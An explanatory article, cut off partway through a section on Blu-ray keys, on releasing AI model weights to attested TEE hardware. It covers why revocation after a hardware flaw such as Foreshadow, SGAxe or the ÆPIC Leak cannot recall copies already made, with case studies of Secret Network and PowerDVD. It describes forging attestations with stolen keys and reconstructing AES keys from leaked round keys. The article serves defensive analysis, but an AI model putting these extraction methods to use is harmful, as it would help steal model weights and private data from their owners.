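# Why AI model weights released to attested hardware cannot be recalled after a hardware flaw

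## How weights are released to attested hardware

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. To run a model, a computer combines its weights with a user's input in a long series of multiplications. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can do this, so the party that controls them, the weight owner, has good reason to keep them on its own machines and sell only access to the model over the internet.

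Some customers do not want to use a hosted service, because their data would have to leave the machines they control. NVIDIA has published a reference design for them. Its *Introduction* compares three arrangements. A hosted service protects the owner's weights, running openly published weights on the customer's machines protects the customer's data, and a third method aims to protect both. In the third method, the owner sends the customer encrypted weights. A separate service holds the decryption key and releases it only after the customer's machine produces signed evidence that it runs approved software inside protected hardware.

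The host is the party that runs the machine, which may be the customer or a cloud company. It controls the machine's ordinary software and often owns the machine, but the weight owner does not trust it to see the weights. The owner therefore relies entirely on the protected hardware to keep them secret. If that hardware has a flaw, the host or an intruder may have copied the weights before anyone else knew of it, and repairing the hardware does not delete the copy.

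### Protected hardware and its signature

Encryption ordinarily protects data in storage and on the network, but not data in use. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a customer guide from another AI developer, explains that while a program runs, the operating system and anyone with privileged access can read its data in memory. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size, so the machine has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

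A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that it generates and never gives to software, and it stops outside programs from reading that memory. Intel's SGX creates TEEs called enclaves, which each protect one program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create TEEs called confidential VMs, which each protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

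Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. A confidential GPU has a protected mode that extends the confidential VM's protection to the AI computation, with an encrypted link between the VM and the GPU. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, the GPU's TEE relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust and to manage the data that flows between them. A flaw in the CPU can therefore undo the GPU's protection even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

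Over a network, a machine with a TEE looks like any other machine, so the weight owner relies on an attestation to tell them apart. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that lists the processor, the firmware and measurements of the software in the TEE. Each measurement is a hash, a short number computed from the software that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The hardware signs the attestation with a secret attestation key that the processor protects, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that ties this key to a genuine chip. Anyone who copies the key can sign false attestations that pass the same checks.

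The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It is large, and includes the processor's design and internal firmware, the GPU and its firmware, and every program that runs inside the confidential VM.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, and it includes guarding a model among its standard examples. In this example, a device attests itself to a manufacturer's service, which then releases either the model or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device.

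### One release in order

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe nearly the same sequence of events.

The weight owner first builds the software that will run inside the TEE, which contains a program that loads and runs the model, a client that requests attestations, and little else. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* also has the owner disable remote login. The software must contain no secrets, because the host could extract them. The owner records the measurement that the finished software should produce, then encrypts the weights W under a key K, producing the ciphertext C = Enc(K, W). The owner deposits K with a key release service, along with a policy listing the hardware, firmware and measurements for which the service may release K. The owner can run this service or rent one from a cloud company. Renting is more convenient,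 but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights.

The host receives the ciphertext C, which can be stored in the virtual machine's disk image, on separate storage, or on a server from which the machine fetches it after starting. C is useless without K, so the owner can leave it in places that the owner does not control. But the host can also keep a copy of C for years, and anyone with a copy can decrypt the weights if they later obtain K. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this risk as "harvest now, decrypt later".

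When the host starts the confidential VM, the machine measures the software as it loads. Each stage measures the next before handing over control. For example, the firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. Changing a driver or configuration file changes the measurement. The host can still load its own program to write the weights to an ordinary disk, but the measurement would then no longer match the approved one.

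The TEE now generates a key pair for this exchange only, with a public key, pk, and a private key that stays in protected memory. The key release service sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The CPU signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the nonce and pk. The GPU signs another, which covers its firmware and shows whether its protected mode is on. Because the nonce is new, the host cannot replay an earlier attestation.

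The key release service verifies the signatures on the evidence and the certificates behind them, then checks the contents against the policy. In NVIDIA's design, it rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, unexpected measurements, disabled security features and any certificate data the manufacturer has revoked. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, the service must end the exchange without releasing a key if it finds a mismatch.

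If everything matches, the service encrypts K under pk and sends the result, Enc(pk, K). The message passes through the host's network and software, but only the TEE has the private key needed to decrypt it.

Inside the TEE, the software recovers K and uses it to decrypt C into the readable weights W. In the two-TEE arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, this happens on the CPU side. The confidential VM then encrypts the weights again and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. The model then starts answering requests.

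Readable weights now exist in at least two places, wherever the owner keeps its original and in the memory of a machine in the host's possession. The table below shows each party's position after the release and partly follows the division of duties in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

| Party | Holds | Does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weight owner | The original weights and the release policy | Control of the machine, its power supply or its network |
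| Key release service | The key K, the expected measurements and a log of releases | Control of the host's machine |
| Host | The ciphertext C, the machine and its ordinary software | K or readable weights, as long as the hardware works |
| TEE on the CPU and GPU | K and the readable weights, while the model runs | Any protection beyond what its own hardware provides |
| Hardware maker | The power to certify attestation keys and to revoke certificates | K or the weights |

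Attestation shows the service a machine's state only at one moment. Birkholz and colleagues note that this state may change immediately after the machine produces its evidence. A nonce reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The more important limit here is that a policy can exclude only the faults its author knows about. A processor with an undiscovered flaw produces the same measurements as a sound one and an equally valid signature, so the service releases the key to both.

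### Three acts that share the name revocation

The natural response when something goes wrong is to revoke, which can mean any of three acts. Different parties carry them out, and each prevents something different.

The weight owner can block future key requests by removing a measurement or a machine from the policy, or by disabling K altogether. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* also provides for an emergency version that stops key release even for approved workloads. In the acceptance test that NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* prescribes for a disabled key, decryption fails "during boot or startup". A machine that restarts therefore cannot decrypt the weights, but a machine that is already running has them in memory and does not need to request the key again.

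The service can also refuse to send the key to old software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone brings back a retired version of the TEE's program that has a known vulnerability. If that version's measurement is still in the policy, the service sends the key, and the attacker exploits the vulnerability to get at the weights. The owner can prevent this by deleting the old measurement from the policy.

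The hardware maker can revoke a machine's certificate by publishing a notice, and every service that checks the notice then rejects attestations made under that certificate. Birkholz and colleagues make verifiers responsible for this check. NVIDIA's attestation software reports a certificate's status as valid, expired, invalid or revoked, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises a user whose GPU has a revoked certificate to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The maker can also withdraw its endorsement from a whole version of the TCB after a flaw, as *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes, and machines must then install an update before their attestations pass again. The service can identify updated machines by their security version number, a counter in the attestation that rises with each fix.

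Certificate revocation has a wider effect than one owner's refusal because it affects every service that checks for revocations. It also makes a copied attestation key useless with those services. But revocation can be slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to endorse their own machines, points out that somebody must first report the compromised machine to its maker, which may then need time to publish the revocation. Until then, attestations from that machine still pass these services' checks.

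The third act, stopping a running workload, is the only one that affects weights already in a TEE's memory. When the confidential VM shuts down, the processor destroys the keys that encrypted its memory, so whatever remains in the memory chips is unreadable. This prevents further use of the model on that machine and further reading of its memory. But the power to stop the workload lies mainly with the host, which can switch the machine off or, as NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows, relaunch and replace the virtual machine. The owner cannot stop the workload directly, but it can write a time limit into the approved software so that the model halts unless the service renews its permission. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* lists expired authorization among the events that a release decision has to withstand. Such a time limit works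 only while the weights stay inside a TEE that runs the owner's software.

### Two ways a flaw exposes the weights

A flaw can let someone read protected memory even when the release was genuine. Approved software starts in a real TEE and the service sends the key to the right place, but the host or an intruder then reads what the processor should have hidden. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several kinds of flaw with this effect, including leaks through the CPU's caches, physical attacks on the memory, errors in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and GPU debugging features that an attacker manages to switch on.

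An attacker can expose the entire model by recovering its decryption key at the right moment, because the host already has the ciphertext on its disk. Many attacks on memory are far too slow to read all of W, since a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, but a key for the common AES-256 cipher has only 32 bytes.

A flaw can also expose the attestation key, and then the attacker does not need a TEE. The attacker generates a key pair on an ordinary computer, asks the service for K and receives a nonce. It then writes an attestation containing the approved measurement, the nonce and its own public key, and signs it with the copied attestation key. This false attestation passes every check, including the nonce check, which only guards against old attestations. The service encrypts K to the attacker's public key, and if the attacker also has C, it can decrypt the weights on an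 unprotected machine.

An attacker can read the weights from memory only on a flawed machine that is running them, but can forge an attestation with the key from any processor that the policy accepts, even one bought for the purpose that never held the weights. The owner can narrow the set of accepted processors by naming individual machines in the policy. Even then, the key release service logs a forged request as a normal release, so the owner cannot detect the forgery from the log alone.

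*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an attack named WireTap in which researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves, and received the network's secret seed. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers extracted attestation keys, some of them from fully updated machines, and used such keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE.

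The ÆPIC Leak was a processor flaw that left old data in a register where a program could read it. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an attacker with only software access could use this one flaw both to extract secrets from running programs and to forge attestations.

### Future access and existing copies

Revocation in all three senses governs only future access. Someone who already holds a copy of the weights can run it without a key, a certificate or the owner's permission. In *Attestable Audit*, the remedy for an attestation report invalidated by a flaw is to rerun the computation on the repaired machine and issue a new report, which serves as well as the old one. Weights cannot be replaced this way because they are a fixed secret, one that loses its usefulness if its value is changed. If the owner encrypts the weights under a new key, the result is a new ciphertext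 of the same weights. The risk after a flaw is disclosed therefore depends on the exposure window, the time during which a flawed machine held the key to the weights or could obtain it. An update or a revocation can end that window but does not affect copies made during it. The disclosure shows that someone could have made such a copy, but not that anyone did.

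## Intel's recovery scheme and the first theft of attestation keys, 2015 to 2018

Intel first shipped SGX in 2015, in its sixth-generation Core processors. The designers expected researchers to find flaws in machines that customers already owned, so they included a process, which Intel calls TCB recovery, for repairing a machine and letting others verify the repair remotely. Foreshadow, an attack published in August 2018, severely tested this process by reading enclave memory and extracting attestation keys.

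*TEE* (Anati, 2016), by an Intel engineer, illustrates the need for recovery with a buyer who pays a small deposit before auditors have finished checking the seller's software. Until the seller fixes what the auditors find, the buyer is in a "window of exposure". The buyer pays the balance only when an attestation shows that the fixes are in place, so only the deposit is at risk. A customer needs all the weights to run a model, so the weight owner cannot release a small part first, and the first release puts the whole model at risk.

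### Keys tied to a version number

A patch alone does not restore trust, because a remote service cannot directly check whether a machine has installed it. The service also cannot rely on the version the machine reports, since an attacker who controls a flawed machine can make it report any version. Intel therefore made the processor's keys depend on its security version number. A patched machine proves that it has the patch by using keys that an unpatched machine cannot compute.

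Each SGX processor of this period stores two secrets in fuses, tiny components that the factory can set only once. Intel generates the provisioning secret and keeps a copy. The chip generates the seal secret, which Intel never learns. Software cannot read either secret, but an enclave can have the processor compute a key from them.

According to Anati, each security fix to the firmware gives the processor new keys through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of Intel's actual derivation is undocumented, but a simple chain has the properties that Anati describes. Let R be the fused provisioning secret, N the highest version number the design allows, and F a one-way function. Each version n then has its own root value P(n):

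P(N) = R

P(n − 1) = F(P(n))

Microcode is the processor's internal firmware, which Intel can update. Version 5 microcode receives P(5), not R. It can apply F to get P(4), P(3) and so on, but to get P(6) it would have to reverse F. After an update to version 6, the processor supplies P(6). An attacker who copied every key the version 5 machine could compute still cannot compute the new ones. The real version number is a 128-bit value that combines counters for several components, but the ordering works the same way.

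The processor computes two important keys from these values. If D is a function that derives keys, s the seal secret, e the enclave's identity and m the version number of the enclave's own software, then in simplified form:

Provisioning key = D(P(n), identity of Intel's provisioning enclave)

Sealing key = D(P(n), s, e, m)

The provisioning key is computed without the seal secret, so Intel can check it against its own copy of R. A machine uses this key to prove to Intel that it is genuine and to show which version it has. It then generates an attestation key at random and registers the public half with Intel. The attestation key is therefore not computed from the fuses, but a machine can register one for version 6 only if it can compute the version 6 provisioning key. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) had already set out the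 rule behind this arrangement, which is that a machine should replace its attestation key when the TCB changes, for example through a microcode update.

### Sealing and the old keys

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops. It can keep data for later by sealing it, which means encrypting the data under its sealing key and storing the result on an ordinary disk. When the enclave starts again on the same processor, it can obtain the same key and decrypt the data.

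Anati and colleagues describe two ways to choose the key. An enclave can tie the key to its own exact measurement, so that any change to the software produces a different key and the new version cannot read the old data. They recommend this where old data, such as a login credential that the service can revoke and replace, would be harmful after a flaw. Alternatively, an enclave can tie the key to its developer's signature. A newer version of the software can then request the keys of older versions, but the processor will not give older versions the newer keys.

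After a processor security update, the patched microcode can still compute the old sealing keys, because otherwise every update would make customers' stored data unreadable. In the support forum thread *Question on SGX UnSealing after TCB recovery*, Intel's staff told a user, Anandakumar, that data sealed with the standard functions stays readable after a firmware update, with no extra steps.

The drawback of this convenience is that a patch does not protect data sealed before it. That data remains encrypted under a key that the flawed version could compute. An attacker who took the key before the patch can use it on any copy of the sealed file, and a host may be able to reinstall the old microcode and attack the file again. Anjuna, which sells software for SGX, recommended in its post *Foreshadow* (2018) that users re-seal old data under keys that only patched machines can obtain. This protects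 the new file but not any copy of the old one that the host may have kept.

The same problem can affect a release of weights if an enclave seals the decryption key K to avoid contacting the key release service after every restart. Anyone with the old sealing key and the old file can then recover K without an attestation, and the service has no record of it. Confidential VMs on Intel processors use TDX, but *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) reports that TDX does not provide sealing. Software in these VMs must therefore request K again or store it another way.

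SGX has one control that resembles deletion. A value called OwnerEpoch is used to calculate every sealing key, and changing it makes all sealed data on the machine unreadable. Anati and colleagues intended it for an owner who sells a computer or sends it for repair. But the machine's owner controls this value and can make the data readable again by restoring the old one, so OwnerEpoch does not protect a weight owner against the host.

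### TCB recovery step by step

Recovery needs work from Intel, from the host and from every service that relies on the machine:

1. Intel writes a patch. It cannot change the circuits of a processor it has sold, but Anati notes that new microcode can work around many hardware faults. SGX does not trust the operating system, so Intel relies on motherboard makers to deliver the microcode in updates to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, as van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, explain.

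2. The host installs the patch and restarts the machine, which raises the version number. The restart matters because an enclave that ran under the old microcode may already have leaked its secrets. According to Intel (2021), the attestation shows the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started. Newer processors can raise the number without a restart, but only after the host has removed every enclave.

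3. The machine computes its new provisioning key and registers a new attestation key with Intel. Intel's software does this automatically. In the current version of the scheme, which no longer uses the registration system of 2018, Intel issues new certificates for the patched machines.

4. Intel gives verifiers new reference data that list the current version numbers. A check on an unpatched machine then returns a status such as "out of date". Intel suggests a grace period before services enforce this, because immediate refusal could cut off a large share of their users. Under Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the new data become the default 12 months after disclosure, though a verifier can ask for them at once.

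5. Each service asks its machines for new attestations and decides which results to accept.

6. The service sends new secrets to the machines that pass and stops honouring the old ones.

Intel describes the purpose of recovery narrowly, as letting SGX users "determine whether updates for vulnerabilities have been applied" on a machine. The first five steps serve that purpose. The sixth is the only one that deals with secrets the service delivered earlier, and it helps only if the service can issue a new secret that makes the old one worthless. Many SGX services could do this. Typically, a machine attested again every 30 days and received a new secret as the old one expired.

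### What Foreshadow exposed

Two teams found the flaw independently. According to *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018), researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported it to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a group from Israel, the United States and Australia did so on 23 January. The public learned of it on 14 August, seven months after the first report. Intel's *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018) lists the affected SGX processors as three generations of Core chips, starting with the sixth, and two families of Xeon E3 chips. The oldest of these had been on sale for about three years when the flaw became public.

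The flaw came from speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting instructions before it has finished checking whether the program may access the data. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but they leave traces in its cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. A program can detect these traces by timing its memory accesses. The processor must decrypt enclave data to work on it, and it keeps the decrypted data in its first-level (L1) cache. Foreshadow allowed software outside an enclave to infer that data from the traces.

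The attacker needed to run software on the same machine, but did not need physical access or a mistake in the enclave's code. The basic form of the attack worked from an ordinary user account. An attacker who controlled the operating system, as an SGX host normally does, could read an enclave's entire memory, even if the enclave never ran an instruction. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) calls it the first direct attack on enclave secrecy that made no assumptions about the enclave's code.

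Intel's own enclaves had the same weakness, including the quoting enclave, which signs attestations. It stored the machine's attestation key on disk in sealed form. The researchers extracted the enclave's sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They then signed false attestations for programs running outside SGX, and Intel's attestation service approved them. A flaw that only let attackers read memory had also made attestation unreliable as proof that a machine was genuine.

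Foreshadow therefore let attackers steal secrets both from a real enclave's memory and by false attestation. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that the second method does not require the real enclave to run, and that an attacker between the service and the enclave could intercept every secret sent.

### One key for a whole group

One stolen attestation key did unusually wide damage because SGX then used a signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Intel had designed EPID to stop services from tracking people by their processors. It puts many processors in a group. Each has its own private key, but verifiers check all their signatures with one group public key. A valid signature proves that some member of the group signed, without revealing which.

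This privacy protection also hid forgeries, because a service could not tell which processor's key had signed an attestation. One stolen key could therefore support any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that a single compromised machine could erode trust in all of SGX. A service had some chance of noticing a key being used in unexpected places only if it used EPID's second mode, which was not fully anonymous and let a verifier recognise a processor it had seen before.

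EPID also made it harder to assess the losses. A service that had used the anonymous mode could not tell from its attestation records which processors had received its secrets. The machines held little evidence either, because Foreshadow left no traces in typical log files, and an attacker with full control of a machine could edit the logs anyway.

### What Intel's recovery restored

Intel released the microcode needed for the repair before the public announcement, under an earlier advisory. It cleared enclave data from the L1 cache when the processor left an enclave. According to Intel, it also raised the version number and gave each machine new sealing and attestation keys.

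One risk remained on machines with hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core and its L1 cache. A program sharing a core with an enclave could still read the enclave's data before the processor cleared it. Intel therefore added the hyperthreading setting to the attestation so that a service could refuse machines with hyperthreading enabled. Those machines also could not decrypt data that an enclave had sealed while hyperthreading was disabled.

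These measures made stolen attestation keys much less useful. According to Anjuna, Intel invalidated the old EPID group, and its attestation service stopped authorising signatures from it. But van Schaik and colleagues later found that the maker of a video player still trusted unpatched machines with the status "out of date", and the researchers could use Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from such machines. Both accounts can be true if Intel's service marked the old signatures as outdated and let each customer decide whether to accept them. In that case, recovery protected only the services that enforced the new status, and the rest remained open to an attack that Intel had already fixed.

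The recovery also relied on the fused secrets staying secret. Foreshadow read keys that the processor had given to enclaves, but the processor does not put the fused secrets into enclave memory. If an attacker knew R, they could compute P(n) for every version, and nobody could learn anything about that processor from a higher version number. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reported that the researcher Mark Ermolov had read the root provisioning key from an Intel processor, although it described an attack as unlikely.

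Within those limits the scheme worked as Intel had designed it, and a careful service could again distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. But suppose the service sent a secret to a machine in March 2018, and the machine, by then patched, passed a new attestation in September. That attestation would show that the machine had the fix in September, but not whether someone had read the enclave's memory in March.

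The CERT Coordination Center's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018), a public warning issued the day after the disclosure, advised users to consider replacing the keys of both the TCB and their SGX applications in case attackers had already taken SGX keys. This was sound advice for users whose secrets were keys, but replacing keys would not recall model weights that had already been released.

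### Replaceable keys and fixed secrets

An attestation key works only while verifiers trust its signatures, and a password works only while a service accepts it. Once the verifiers or the service accept a replacement and refuse the old one, a thief's copy is useless. A fixed secret, such as a model's weights, a film or a medical record, is useful for its content, so a stolen copy cannot be made useless this way.

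Encryption keys fall between the two. An owner can encrypt new data under a new key, but the old key still decrypts any old ciphertext that someone has kept. Replacing the key K after it leaks therefore does not protect copies of the weights already encrypted under it.

| Stolen secret | What the owner can do | What the stolen copy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Register a new key and have verifiers reject the old one | Deceive services that still accept outdated machines |
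| Password or login credential | Cancel it and issue another | Nothing, once every service rejects it |
| Key for stored data | Encrypt the data under a new key | Decrypt any old copy of the data |
| Model weights | Encrypt the same weights under a new key | Run the model |

*A Formal Foundation for Recoverability* (Crews, 2022) defines two properties that help explain the difference. A system is recoverable if a finite series of actions after a break-in restores its protection from then on. It has bounded lookback if actions taken before the break-in keep an earlier period safe. EnclaveDB, a database that runs in an SGX enclave and encrypts everything under one key, has neither property. Crews built a prototype that has both because it changes the key at intervals. The analysis assumes an attacker who breaks in only once and does not obtain the processor's fused secrets.

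The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose an attacker reads an enclave's secret once. If the service replaces the secret with an unrelated one each period, the attacker learns only the secret for that period. Model weights stay the same from one period to the next, so a single reading reveals what the enclave protected in earlier periods and will protect in later ones, however often the owner changes the encryption around them.

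An owner could respond by training a new model, which the earlier theft would not expose, and sending it to the patched machines. The stolen copy would lose some commercial value as better models appeared, but it would still run as well as it did on the day of the theft.

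## Fixed secrets taken from enclaves, 2020 to 2022

After Foreshadow, a service could protect itself by refusing machines without Intel's patch. In 2020, however, an attack called SGAxe extracted attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's service rated as trusted. It used the technique in *CacheOut* (Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020), which forces enclave data out of the processor's L1 cache into a buffer that the attacker can read. Intel's service accepted attestations signed with the stolen keys until Intel revoked them, and the researchers ran a Twitter account that signed attestations for anyone who asked. The remedy was again new microcode and a TCB recovery.

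That remedy works for attestation keys, but two products of the same period used SGX to protect fixed secrets: Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, and PowerDVD, a program that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. In both cases, many machines that the operator did not own received decryption keys after passing attestation, much as a host receives the key to a model's weights. Van Schaik and colleagues broke both products in a study called SGX.Fail.

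### One seed for a whole network

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep and check together. On most blockchains anyone can read every transaction, but Secret Network encrypts transactions and processes them inside SGX enclaves. It launched this feature in September 2020, and by October 2022 its tokens had a total market value of about $150 million.

Every node's enclave has to decrypt the transactions it processes, so all the enclaves shared one master secret, the consensus seed. This was a random number of 32 bytes that the network's first node generated inside its enclave. Secret Network's documentation shows how the enclave derived the other keys from it. In simplified form, if S is the seed, H is a key derivation function and i is a number that stands for a purpose, then:

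k(i) = H(S, i)

For example, k(2) is the private key that decrypts the transactions users send to the network, and the keys that encrypt account balances and other stored data are derived from k(3). Anyone who knows the seed S can compute all of these keys. The seed did not change between the network's launch and the breach.

A new node obtained the seed S much as a host obtains K. Its enclave generated a key pair, and the node published the public key on the blockchain with an attestation. The enclaves of existing nodes checked the attestation, encrypted S to the new public key and published the result. The new enclave decrypted S and sealed it on the node's disk, so the node did not have to attest again after every restart.

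Nodes that proposed new blocks of transactions had to deposit at least about $35,100. Nodes that only followed the ledger needed only a valid attestation, because developers and public ledger-viewing websites rely on them. In *SGX.Fail*, a talk on the study, Genkin and Garman put the cost of joining at less than one dollar. Every user's privacy therefore depended on the weakest machine that could pass attestation.

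### How the researchers extracted the seed

The researchers used the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in the part of the processor that handles interrupts (signals that make it pause its current work to respond). Software controls this part by reading and writing a special page of memory addresses. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (*ÆPIC Leak*, 2022) found that on most Intel processors of the 10th to 12th generations, reading an undefined part of this page returned old data from the processor's caches. The attack therefore reads data directly, whereas Foreshadow had to infer it from timing. It requires administrator access, which the operator of an SGX host has. Borrello and colleagues used it to extract SGX attestation keys in a few seconds.

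Secret Network's community believed that the flaw did not affect the network, because its documentation required nodes to have a feature found on servers and the original paper had not attacked any processor with that feature. Van Schaik and colleagues found that the network also admitted machines without it, and that one family of Xeon server processors shared its design with vulnerable desktop chips. They bought a server with one of these processors, registered it as an ordinary node and received the seed in a sealed file.

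The ÆPIC Leak revealed at most three quarters of the bytes in every second cache line (the small block in which a cache stores data) of an enclave's data. This was enough to recover an AES key. Before decrypting, AES expands its key into a series of round keys. The researchers made the enclave open the sealed file, paused it just after this expansion and read what they could of the round keys. Because each round key is computed from the one before, they could calculate the missing bytes of one of them and then work back to the original key. They did not know which round key they had recovered, so they tried each of the ten possibilities on the sealed file, which has a built-in integrity check that only the right key passes.

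The researchers used the seed to decrypt one of their own transactions on the main network and the hidden image in a digital collectible they had created for the test. According to the study's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, they also signed a public message with a key that only someone with the seed could compute, and then disposed of the main network's keys.

With the same seed, an attacker could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began and reconstruct users' balances and transfer histories, including those for Ether and the digital dollar USDC. Most funds were safe from theft because the blockchain did not rely on enclaves to decide who owned what. But an attacker using a machine that joined in 2022 could expose private payments made in 2020.

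### Flawed machines that still passed

The researchers' server joined the network weeks after the ÆPIC Leak became public. Secret Network's nodes checked its rating from Intel's attestation service, but the service still rated it as trusted because Intel had not yet configured the service to reject unpatched machines. Intel planned to make that change by 7 March 2023, seven months after the disclosure.

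Intel waited because many owners did not yet have the BIOS updates that deliver SGX microcode. Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long these updates took for six earlier SGX flaws. They collected every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for microcode. Of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates they found, about 5,300 were the first to fix a particular flaw on a particular product.

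The median delay between a flaw's disclosure and the BIOS update ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days. Some products received a fix before the flaw became public, while others waited many months. These figures probably understate how long products stayed vulnerable, since they leave out products that never received a fix and the time owners took to install updates.

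Microsoft was often faster, releasing updates for three of the six flaws within a week and taking 83 days at its slowest. However, Windows loads microcode after the processor has derived its keys, so on machines that used EPID these updates could not raise the security version number. These machines therefore could not prove they had the fix, and their attestations still came back as out of date.

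Genkin and Garman describe a conflict between customers who need quick enforcement and customers who need time to update. Intel's service used one enforcement date for all customers. After the researchers reported their findings, Intel brought enforcement forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines. Enforcement for popular servers and desktops began only in January 2023.

A weight owner whose policy accepts only machines rated as trusted will still admit machines with a published flaw until the manufacturer changes their rating. To exclude them sooner, the owner has to read the manufacturer's security notices and act on them before the attestation service is updated.

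### What the network changed

The last date below comes from *Secret Network 1.7 Release Notes*. The others come from *How Stuff Gets eXposed* and Secret Network (2022), a notice by SCRT Labs, the company that develops the network.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Borrello and colleagues report the ÆPIC Leak to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 to 3 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that the flaw exposes the seed and notify SCRT Labs |
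| 4 October 2022 | SCRT Labs stops all registration of new nodes |
| 2 November 2022 | An upgrade expels vulnerable nodes, and registration reopens for unaffected processors |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's service begins to reject some unpatched machines |
| 1 March 2023 | Scheduled date of the upgrade that replaces the seed |

SCRT Labs stopped registration within about a day by cancelling the credential that the network used with Intel's attestation service. New machines could no longer receive the seed, but nodes that had already registered still had it on their disks. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* divides the attack into two phases. The attacker first registers a vulnerable machine and receives the sealed file, which takes no special skill. The attacker then extracts the seed from the file, which takes expertise but no contact with the network. Someone who had registered a vulnerable machine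 before 4 October could therefore extract the seed years later.

The November upgrade deleted the expelled nodes' secrets, but a node's operator could have copied the sealed file beforehand, and the network could not delete that copy. Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to plan for this problem, since attackers can often break an enclave "after the fact".

The final repair was a new seed, which each node requested from a service run by SCRT Labs, according to Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*. The service sent the node a random challenge and released the seed only after receiving a new attestation that included the challenge. Transactions made after the upgrade to the new seed were safe from anyone who had only the old one. Until the upgrade, the old seed still protected new transactions, so an attacker who had extracted it by 4 October could read nearly five more months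 of them.

Earlier data stayed encrypted under the old seed, so every new node received both seeds, the new one for current data and the old one for the network's history. The old seed therefore continued to spread to new machines after the breach, and a later flaw in any of them could expose it again. The developers were also working on a way to re-encrypt stored data under a new seed. This would let nodes stop using the old seed, but any copies people had already made from the public ledger would still be encrypted under it. According to Secret Network, the network changed its seed again in 2025 after researchers demonstrated an attack on the memory bus.

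SCRT Labs and the researchers disagreed about whether anyone else had taken the seed in 2022. SCRT Labs said it was confident that no data had leaked, and it considered a hidden attack possible in theory but implausible. It estimated that the flaw affected fewer than 5% of the nodes that had joined. About 20 vulnerable machines, including the researchers' own, had joined since the flaw became public, and SCRT Labs traced nearly all the others to known participants.

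The researchers replied that nobody could know for certain. They pointed out that an attacker with a normal node could have used it to prepare a sealed file for a vulnerable machine without registering that machine on the blockchain, and so would not appear in SCRT Labs' count. Borrello and colleagues add that an attack may leave no traces in ordinary logs.

SCRT Labs' evidence makes a theft during those eight weeks unlikely, because few suspicious machines joined. The evidence is weaker for the period before August 2022, when vulnerable processors were already on sale, and it depends on known participants not having extracted the seed themselves. A key release log would give a weight owner similar evidence, since it records who received the key but not what they did with it.

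### Blu-ray keys and discs already sold

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a personal computer. The licence required hardware protection, and CyberLink said SGX was the only method available. PowerDVD used SGX to hide the keys for AACS, the discs' encryption system.

A film company cannot change a disc after selling it, so each disc must contain everything a future player needs except the player's own secret device keys. The film is on the disc in encrypted form, together with a table called the media key block. Decryption takes three steps:

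1. The player uses its device keys and the media key block to obtain the media key.
2. It combines the media key with the disc's identification number to obtain a volume key.
3. It uses the volume key to decrypt the title key, which decrypts the film.

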